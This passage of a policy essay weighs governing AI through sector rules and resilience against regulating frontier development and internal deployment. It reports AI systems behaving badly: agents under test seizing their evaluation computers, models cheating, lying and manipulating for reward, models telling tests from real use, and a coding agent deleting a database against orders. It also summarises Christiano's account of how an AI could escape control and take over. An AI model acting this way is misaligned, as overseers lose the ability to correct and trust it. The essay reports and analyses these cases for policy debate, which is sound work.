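# Does governing AI through resilience and sector rules leave frontier development ungoverned?

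## How a frontier model is made, and where rules can apply to it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are large neural networks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can write, translate, program and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments that want to limit the risks can set rules for the companies that build these models, for the hospitals, banks and individuals that use them, or for both. One of the main disputes in AI policy is how much to rely on each kind of rule.

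In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of, and expect its effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They therefore favor rules for each field in which AI is used and a society that can withstand harm. Critics who worry about losing control of AI answer that such rules start too late, because the most capable models do a great deal of work inside the companies that build them before anyone else uses them. Judging that objection requires knowing what happens to a model, in what order, and who controls it at each stage.

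### From training data to everyday use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide a model's life into stages, and warn that the stages overlap in practice. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the two camps do not really disagree about the sequence.

Developers first collect, clean and filter an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. In pretraining, they feed this data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes an error, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths, known as weights. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, in effect a very large file of numbers, and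 whoever has the file has the model. At this stage the developer has it, though sometimes the developer is working on chips rented from a computing provider. The provider can tell how much capacity the developer is using, but can infer little from that about what the model can do. Governments can influence pretraining through policies on access to chips and data, because it depends so heavily on both.

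Post-training turns the base model into something useful. The most important technique here is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises others. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training. The developer still holds the model and outsiders still see almost nothing of it, but the model now attempts tasks, sometimes with tools. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's account of its own procedures, the responsible way to train a frontier model is without live internet access. OpenAI trains its models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It tightened these arrangements after the hack of the AI company Hugging Face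 in July 2026.

Developers alternate between training a model and testing it. Capability tests measure what the model can do, including harmful things such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Safety tests check how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. In 2025, several companies added safeguards before releasing models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. But Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous capability can therefore go unnoticed. Outsiders mostly see the results that a developer publishes or is legally required to report.

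The company then starts using the model internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This stage differs from development because the system is doing useful work, and from release because no customer has access. Internal versions can differ a good deal from what the public later gets. Some are "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request. Some can read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. When a company releases a product, users complain about it, and researchers and competitors examine it. Internal use produces none of those signals, so a regulator knows little more than what the company has told it.

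*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first inside their developers, and that some might only ever be used there. There is now some evidence of a gap between internal and public models. OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), written for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's summary of that reporting, *'Stop training new models'*, says the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and that some employees want training to stop altogether while others think the problems can be fixed. Outsiders cannot examine these models, so the size of the gap is hard to judge from press reports. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does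 not automatically make it safe.

Development and internal deployment are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. OpenAI uses three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. An advisory group and a board committee may review or oversee those decisions, but both belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. The research stage includes using models, as long as they stay in a sandbox. A model that runs experiments there for the next model might count as research under OpenAI's scheme and as internal deployment under Kwon and Casper's. A law that exempts research has to define where research ends and internal deployment begins. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act (2025)* treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

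Before releasing a model, the developer combines it with other parts to make a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds an interface, filters and web access. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and gives customers access over the internet, so it can still change or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, and nobody can recall them. Both kinds of release let outsiders test the model for themselves.

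Adoption is the last stage and takes the longest. For example, a retailer might build a customer-service assistant on another company's model, or a government agency might use a model to sort applications. The adopter controls how the system fits into its work, but often doesn't control the model itself. Its customers, its staff and any regulator that already supervises its field can see what happens. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but Narayanan and Kapoor caution that wide availability is a poor guide to how much a technology has changed the way organisations work.

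### Sector rules, resilience and two older tools

Sectoral regulation means rules for using AI in a particular field, enforced by that field's own regulator. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. If a company wants to sell software that diagnoses disease from medical scans, the agency can demand evidence that the software is safe and works for its stated purpose. Its oversight begins with the medical product, and it has no general authority over what an AI developer does internally with an unreleased model.

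Checks at the point of use can catch problems that a developer misses. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool made by Epic, a health-records company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This was partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the problem.

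Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb harm, recover and adapt. In cybersecurity, for example, a hospital patches known holes in its software and keeps offline backups of its records. If an attacker still gets in and locks the records, the hospital restores them from the backups and continues operating, though somewhat worse off.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their case for resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who in *Resilience* (2017) sort ways of governing an emerging technology by when they are applied and whether they tend to permit or restrict it.

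| Approach | When it acts | Tendency | Marchant and Stevens's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | An autonomous-vehicle accident |
| Resilience | After harm, with planning beforehand | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

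Risk analysis uses the available data to estimate a danger and reduce it to an acceptable level, which works badly when the data do not exist. Precaution holds a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, so any benefits are lost in the meantime. Liability makes those who cause injury pay for it, but victims may be unable to prove the cause, and the company may be bankrupt by the time they try.

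Marchant and Stevens class resilience as an after-the-fact approach because its measures take effect only once something has gone wrong, even if they were prepared long before. A hospital, for example, backs up its data in advance but uses the backup only after a loss. Narayanan and Kapoor count the preparation too, so they describe resilience as combining before-the-fact and after-the-fact elements. They also broaden the term to include lowering the chance that a shock leads to harm, where a shock is an event such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden jump in what attackers can do. Patching fits this broader definition better than the original one, since a good patch stops the attack from succeeding. Their version of resilience therefore includes a fair amount of prevention, most of it applied to the systems an attack would target and very little to the model.

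Marchant and Stevens put AI in the resilience row because they judged the risk of a destructive superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They recommended monitoring, plus kill switches in case a harmful application emerged. They also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible, and they placed the flu virus in the table on that basis. AI's place in the table therefore depends on a 2017 judgement of its risk. Someone who judges the risk differently today could accept the whole framework and still move frontier development to another row.

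### Misalignment and loss of control

Misuse, accidents and misalignment are often confused in this debate. In misuse, a person with bad intentions uses a working system to do harm, such as a fraudster who has a model write phishing emails. In an accident, nobody means harm and the system fails to work as designed. Misalignment, as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. Nobody means harm here either, but the system follows a design or instructions that fail to capture what people wanted. Their example is a program trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to keep circling one area and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

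Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause, but many cases of misalignment, including the boat, don't lead to loss of control. Official definitions differ on how bad things must get. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". Barrett and colleagues also note that people can lose control suddenly or over years, and that they can lose it passively, when they stop exercising meaningful oversight.

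Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook on loss of control from the research group Apollo Research, propose grades:

- *Deviation* covers harm that is limited and easy to contain. A coding system wiped a company's production database after instructions to change nothing. An OpenAI agent bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
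- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at enormous cost. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery takes a long time.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would.

The boundary between the lower two grades is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which the playbook adapts from a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used for national-level events. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Eight were bounded, four were strict, and none fell below that boundary, so the researchers do not count deviation as loss of control proper. The grades are useful for separating a deleted database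 from a catastrophe, but they are not very precise. The playbook is supposed to rank scenarios by both severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, yet it uses the same dollar estimate for both. It also does not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

The playbook also allows that loss of control could occur without misalignment, through what it calls "pure malfunctions". An accident could therefore lead to loss of control too, which is one reason to use separate terms for the causes and the result.

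### The stages in dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, and that regulators are right to focus on use. But they also support some measures that apply partly inside AI developers, such as transparency requirements for those building high-stakes systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Other proposals would regulate how a developer uses its own models internally. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, discusses an idea from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a company should have to wait after training a model before using it to help develop a more capable one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer later. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, would also require the company to have the model in public use for at least 90 days before using it to help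 build its successor. Both versions cover activity inside the company that medical and financial regulators have no reason to examine. Whether governments need such rules depends on which stages public rules must reach: training, testing, internal deployment, release or adoption.

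## The case for governing AI where it is used

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the opposing view than the title suggests. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They also accept the outline of the worry that more capable systems could gain more power, meaning the ability to change the world around them, until people could no longer control them. The disagreement is over where to intervene. People who expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the system's aims fit human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in alignment and more in people's ability to limit an AI system's power.

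Most of their policy follows from this. If safety depends on a model's power rather than its aims, governments can work on the hospitals, banks and networks that control how much access it gets, instead of having to worry about the company that trains it.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "normal technology" includes electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to reject the idea that AI is an exception to everything history teaches about technology.

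AI can be a "normal" technology and still have unpredictable effects. AI companions, and the delusions that some users develop with flattering chatbots ("AI psychosis"), surprised most observers. The AI manipulation of elections that many people had forecast did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions must get better at reacting to harms nobody foresaw. They also admit that their original essay presented resilience mainly as an answer to catastrophes and said too little about using it against these more diffuse harms.

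The guide also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize deployment. Many companies, agencies and individuals have to make decisions before a new capability affects society, and each decision is a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this holds even for AI that improves itself, because a system cannot remove an outside limit simply by improving its own design. Narayanan was more cautious in a later keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) as a possible cause.

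### Why the defences belong outside the model

Phishing illustrates the argument for downstream defence, which means protecting the places where harm would land. A criminal who wants to trick an employee of a large company into revealing a password can have a model scan social media for personal details, pick out promising targets and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a marketing department might ask for much the same email. The criminal's own software combines the steps into an attack, and the model has no access to that software. The model therefore cannot write persuasive emails for marketers without also helping the criminal.

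A developer could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information, to help it judge the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make things worse, because it breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which nobody gets more access than a task requires, and gives attackers more personal data to steal. They credit alignment training with making chatbots less offensive and casual misuse somewhat harder, but they consider a model's refusals too brittle to be the main defence and don't expect that to change.

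This reasoning works best for abilities with many innocent uses, and less well for requests that are clearly dangerous even with little context, such as a request for detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on a separate argument, that a would-be attacker can already find much of the information online and still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill.

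So they would put the main protection at those later steps. Defenses against phishing include email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, all of which defenders developed over decades against human criminals. Defenses against biological attack include checking orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials.

AI can strengthen these defences too. For example, Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which look for flaws in a program by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make their models useless for finding flaws, defenders will lose this help, while determined attackers will train their own models.

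An attacker can use a new capability without the slow work of reorganising a company around it, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), so this part of the case doesn't rely on slow adoption. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability. Computer worms, which spread through networks by themselves, upset that balance for a while, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society responded with automated testing, faster patching and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), and did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. In their precedent, society recovered after billions of dollars of damage. This supports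 their view that societies can adapt to a new kind of attack, but it is not evidence that adapting will be painless, and they don't claim that it will.

### From human attackers to misaligned systems

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply these defences to misalignment. They argue that a hospital that has secured its network against criminals with AI tools is also partly protected against an AI system that breaks in unprompted. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk that further research might show to be zero, so they prefer measures that are worth having even if it is.

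The hardest case for this argument is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running programs, that escapes and copies itself. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the possibility at the start of Part III of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, among the reasons their optimism about accidents might be wrong. They imagine the failure at "a relatively inconspicuous deployer", an organisation using AI that few people are watching. They classify it as a misalignment risk and defer the discussion. The later pages give their general defences against misalignment but don't return to the self-copying agent or explain how anyone would find and shut down the copies. The essay also has little on an agent escaping from the company that is still building it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had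 paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

### How a system earns authority

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody would give so much authority to a system with no record in smaller jobs. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

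Their own examples suggest the feature is less dependable than that. Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis tool when it failed. New York City released a chatbot, evidently without adequate testing, that told businesses to break the law. In both cases people found the fault and the damage stayed limited, so the examples support the weaker claim that organisations stop trusting systems that fail visibly, but sometimes trust them too early.

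A system might also behave well only until it has gained enough power to do otherwise, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem for developers to work on during development and throughout deployment. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and fall back on downstream defences if they miss something. But the case for governing use then depends partly on developers testing their models well. The International AI Safety Report finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this testing less reliable because a system could behave well when observed and still behave badly once deployed.

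### Keeping people in charge

Once a system is in use, Narayanan and Kapoor want people to control it without approving its every action. People who must approve everything tend to stop checking carefully, or their organisation loses business to a competitor with fewer checks. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead borrow methods from fields that already manage dangerous or unreliable machinery, which don't require an organisation to understand the model's aims. An organisation can audit a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitor it for behaviour outside the expected range. It can install circuit breakers, which halt operations when some measure crosses a safety limit, and fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. It can also restrict the system's access to data and make its actions reversible.

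Narayanan and Kapoor expect overseeing AI to make up a growing share of human jobs, much as factory workers went from manual labour to supervising machines. Companies will be constantly tempted to remove human checks and let AI run whole tasks, because the checks take time. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will mostly keep companies from doing this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, but they also want regulation that requires organisations to keep people in control.

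Their confidence that people can do this depends on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. If that prediction is wrong, supervisors could be easier to manipulate than the essay assumes, and the controls that rely on a person's judgement would weaken first.

### Rules for each use

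Narayanan and Kapoor prefer rules on use partly because a company that builds a general-purpose model cannot know every setting in which others will use it. A law that makes the company responsible for the risks of each setting therefore demands something the company cannot do. A regulator that already supervises a field knows the setting and usually has powers to act. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs allowed exchanges to halt trading. Regulators of self-driving cars set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a big part of why it fell behind its safer rival, Waymo.

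They don't claim that sectoral regulation always works. Social media companies used AI to choose what people see, competed to make their feeds more compelling, and faced little effective regulation. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the fault to a product, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds cause. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan said that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media, and that governments must respond faster to AI. Sectoral regulation could fail in the same way for an AI product whose harms are hard to trace.

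The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need deeper analysis. This is a large exclusion for an argument about use, because armed forces may give AI systems some of the most consequential tasks, and the civilian regulators in the essay's examples don't supervise the military.

For civilian uses, Narayanan and Kapoor want rules that help good systems spread as well as rules that stop bad ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan sums up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." One model is the Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones, which gave operators clear requirements and led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour stronger social safety nets and suggest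 taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They warn against labelling a whole field "high-risk", since an insurer might use AI to decide claims or just to read text from scanned forms.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Against catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, and sort the measures into four groups:

- *Strengthening society in general.* Governments would protect the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
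- *Building the capacity to respond.* This includes research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, public AI literacy, international cooperation, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.
- *Preparing specific defences.* Examples are early-warning systems, incentives for software developers and other defenders to adopt AI, mandatory reports of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
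- *Spreading AI and its oversight more widely.* Governments would promote competition, including through open-weight models, make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

The main exceptions to the emphasis on use are transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which give outsiders information about AI developers. Neither by itself lets a regulator stop a training run or bar a company from using its own model.

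The programme would require extensive government involvement. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call for legislation, funding and cooperation across agencies. They want experts to use AI to attack the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, so that these organisations can fix their weaknesses, and they want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. Trusted experts would also use AI to try to make dangerous compounds, to find gaps in biological defences.

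They oppose "extraordinary" intervention. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They regard American export controls on chips as modest, and think voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders useful time to prepare. They object more strongly to licences for building or releasing models, partly because they expect such controls to keep expanding.

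So far, governments have adopted little of the programme. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, where they and their opponents largely agree. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still describes resilience as the most neglected part of society's defences. A government relying on these measures today would be relying mostly on defences it has yet to build, though the lack of progress doesn't show that the measures would fail.

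### If the view turns out to be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups of measures as "no regret" policies, meaning they would help however AI develops. But they don't say the same of policies that spread AI more widely. If AI is a normal technology, more competition and open models make society less dependent on a few companies and their mistakes. If it isn't, they write, the same policies "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They see no compromise that removes this conflict, because containing a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, and they regard concentrated power as one of AI's main dangers.

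They recommend pursuing these measures anyway, though cautiously and "for now". One reason is political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also ask policymakers to become better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes. They name some things to watch, such as how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks, but they don't specify the level at which policy should change.

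Some of these decisions would be easier to reverse than others. A government could merge its regulators or stop promoting competition, but it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Policymakers would therefore need to recognise the change in trajectory before a developer released a model that made the change matter.

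## The case that the danger arises before any of those rules apply

Critics of the normal-technology view think a model could do enormous damage before its developer releases it. They emphasise different parts of the argument, which in full has five premises:

1. The most capable AI systems exist first inside the companies that develop them.
2. A misaligned system could do decisive harm from inside the company.
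3. Rules on use and downstream defences take effect only after a developer releases the system or the system makes contact with the outside world.
4. Progress inside the companies can outrun everyone else's ability to adapt.
5. Some failures would leave nobody able to recover.

The critics conclude that public rules must cover development, including the training and internal use of models nobody outside the developer has seen. Their premises also support three narrower complaints, each of which could be right even if the others were wrong.

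| Complaint | Premises it needs | Why it can do without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the rules start too late in a model's life | 1, 2 and 3 | Harm from inside a company would escape the rules even if it came slowly and people could repair it |
| Speed: outside defences will not be ready in time | 4 | A developer that released every model at once could still catch defenders unprepared |
| Survivability: society may not get to learn from the failure | 5 | A permanent failure could come after decades, or from a model in public use |

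A government that accepted only the complaint about speed could leave training unregulated and delay releases until defenders caught up. If it accepted only the complaint about survivability, it could ban AI from the few uses where a mistake would be permanent. Neither policy helps if the harm begins before release, so the case for rules on development depends heavily on premise 2. That premise is also the hardest to test, because it concerns systems more capable than today's.

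### The first users are the developers

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Its 2025 paper, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly rely on simple statistical tools. The paper argues that these are the wrong organisations to watch because the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own work, so caution in hospitals does not slow them down.

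The reply also cites two studies as evidence of fast adoption elsewhere. In one, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in the other, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much work depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right about doctors and lawyers, though, because a few companies using their own models would be enough.

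Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers have the models first, but doubt that a dangerous enough system can come out of a laboratory. They explain why in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors that Asterisk published in November 2025. The essay defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it will require experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

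In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be more than people could compete with or control. Christiano helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks in the interview only for himself.

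Recent results in mathematics somewhat favour Christiano. In October 2026, AI systems produced a surge of advances that he thinks surpassed the previous decade's, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A year earlier, both sides had written in Asterisk that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast now looks too cautious, at least for mathematics. But mathematics doesn't require customers or laboratory animals, so these results don't show that a system could learn to run a company or win a political fight without experience outside the data centre. Christiano expects similar gains in AI research, though he grants that it is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power.

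### From cheating on tests to taking control

In the first of his three Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, Christiano discussed why an AI system would turn against the company that built it. His answer starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Developers have several ways to reduce the problem, but Christiano doesn't think they can count on any of them yet.

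Christiano sees the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an early version of what could follow. Agents that OpenAI was testing gained control of the computers running their evaluation. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, with two main differences: the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they did not aim for complete control. The attack is good evidence that a system can break out of a test and do harm before release. Because those differences are large, it is much weaker evidence that the system would go on to seek power.

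Christiano thinks the same kind of incident with a far stronger model, which he calls GPT-10, could be hard for humanity to recover from. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the interview persuasive overall but says many people probably don't believe this claim. He thinks it could be true, but he lists ways such an incident might end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. Premise 2 can hold even if these milder endings are possible, as long as they are unreliable.

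### Defences that don't depend on release

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for sectoral regulation, because such regulation begins with a product or a use. It is only half true for downstream defences, because a system that escapes from a developer still has to break into other computers, recruit people or obtain materials, and defenders can protect against each of these in advance.

The coverage complaint therefore weakens the case for sector rules more than the case for resilience. To rebut resilience as well, a critic has to argue that the defences would fail even if they were already in place. The AI Futures Project makes this argument with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is probably enough against everyone else but useless against Mossad.

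Ordinary security relies on three assumptions: defenders can trust some parts of their own system, attackers will spend less than a government would, and the law will remain in force after an attack. A superintelligent adversary could violate all three. Intelligence agencies can't make the first assumption, so they put great effort into checking that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project compares this checking to alignment, and would rather avoid having a superintelligent adversary than try to keep one out.

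The group still wants the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because they could give people more time while AI is close to human ability, but it expects them to fail later. It also doubts that AI-powered defence would help against misaligned systems, since the defender's AI might also be misaligned and make a deal with the attacker's. In a footnote, it accepts that defence might be possible if some of the systems were aligned. The Mossad comparison assumes a vastly superior attacker, and it doesn't show how far today's systems are from being one or how much time the controls would provide.

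### A steep curve without a jump

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but doesn't find this reassuring. It compares the change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast the change will be.

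Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and the two sides disagree about why. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to safety, which kept developers from testing cars on real roads as quickly as a program can play chess against itself. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months. It attributes the delay to how much data AI needs to learn a skill, and sees no reason why future systems must need as much. This is a fair objection to treating such delays as inevitable, but it doesn't show that AI will need less data soon.

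Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" ability in just a few months (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. He based this partly on a finding by Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which he reads as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months.

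Other critics have forecast slower progress. When they signed the joint essay, the three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The complaint about speed can still hold on the later dates, because even 2035 would leave governments less time than they needed to catch up with social media. Premise 4 fails only if progress inside the companies is slow by regulators' standards, and that depends on whether slow adoption outside the companies holds back research inside them.

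### How a takeover might defeat recovery

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as people do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

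Christiano devoted his second lecture to how AI might escape human control. A system trying to do so could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion. As Gibbs reports, Christiano thinks an ordinary person might not know whether to blame the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing it. According to BetaKit, he also expects advanced systems to be capable of developing new weapons and seizing control of robots and other infrastructure. Switching everything off would require agreement among many people, some of whom would lose out by giving up AI while their rivals kept it.

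This scenario undermines the ability to respond, which resilience depends on. A hospital can restore its records from backups only if its staff know what happened and still control the building. Likewise, a society needs some agreement about what went wrong before it can recover. The appendix to the AI Futures Project's reply similarly warns of having "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk.

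However, parts of the scenario depend on AI already being widespread. A system can't seize robots that haven't been built, and it would have more trouble disrupting a government that had kept AI away from critical decisions. Limits on use would therefore make this kind of takeover harder, even if they could not prevent it. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for current systems. In Asterisk, the team joined Narayanan and Kapoor in opposing autonomous AI control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.

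Christiano has given several estimates of the danger, which depend on different periods and assumptions:

- Over the next three years, he sees a "high risk" of a takeover, and declines to attach one number to it.
- Over the next year, he told Patel, the risk is closer to 10% than to 1%. It would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.
- If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

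He admits that these are subjective opinions. He has no quantitative model and no similar past events to compare with. Narayanan and Kapoor give the same two reasons for keeping such estimates out of policy. The two sides agree about how weak the numbers are but disagree about what to do when better ones don't exist.

The AI Futures Project argues that governments routinely act on risks they can't measure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at between 16% and 40%, yet nobody proposes ignoring nuclear war. In early 2020, some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative because it had not yet happened. The group admits it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Its argument is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor object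 mainly to restrictions, and the argument doesn't settle how much a government may restrict a company because of an uncertain risk.

### What both sides signed

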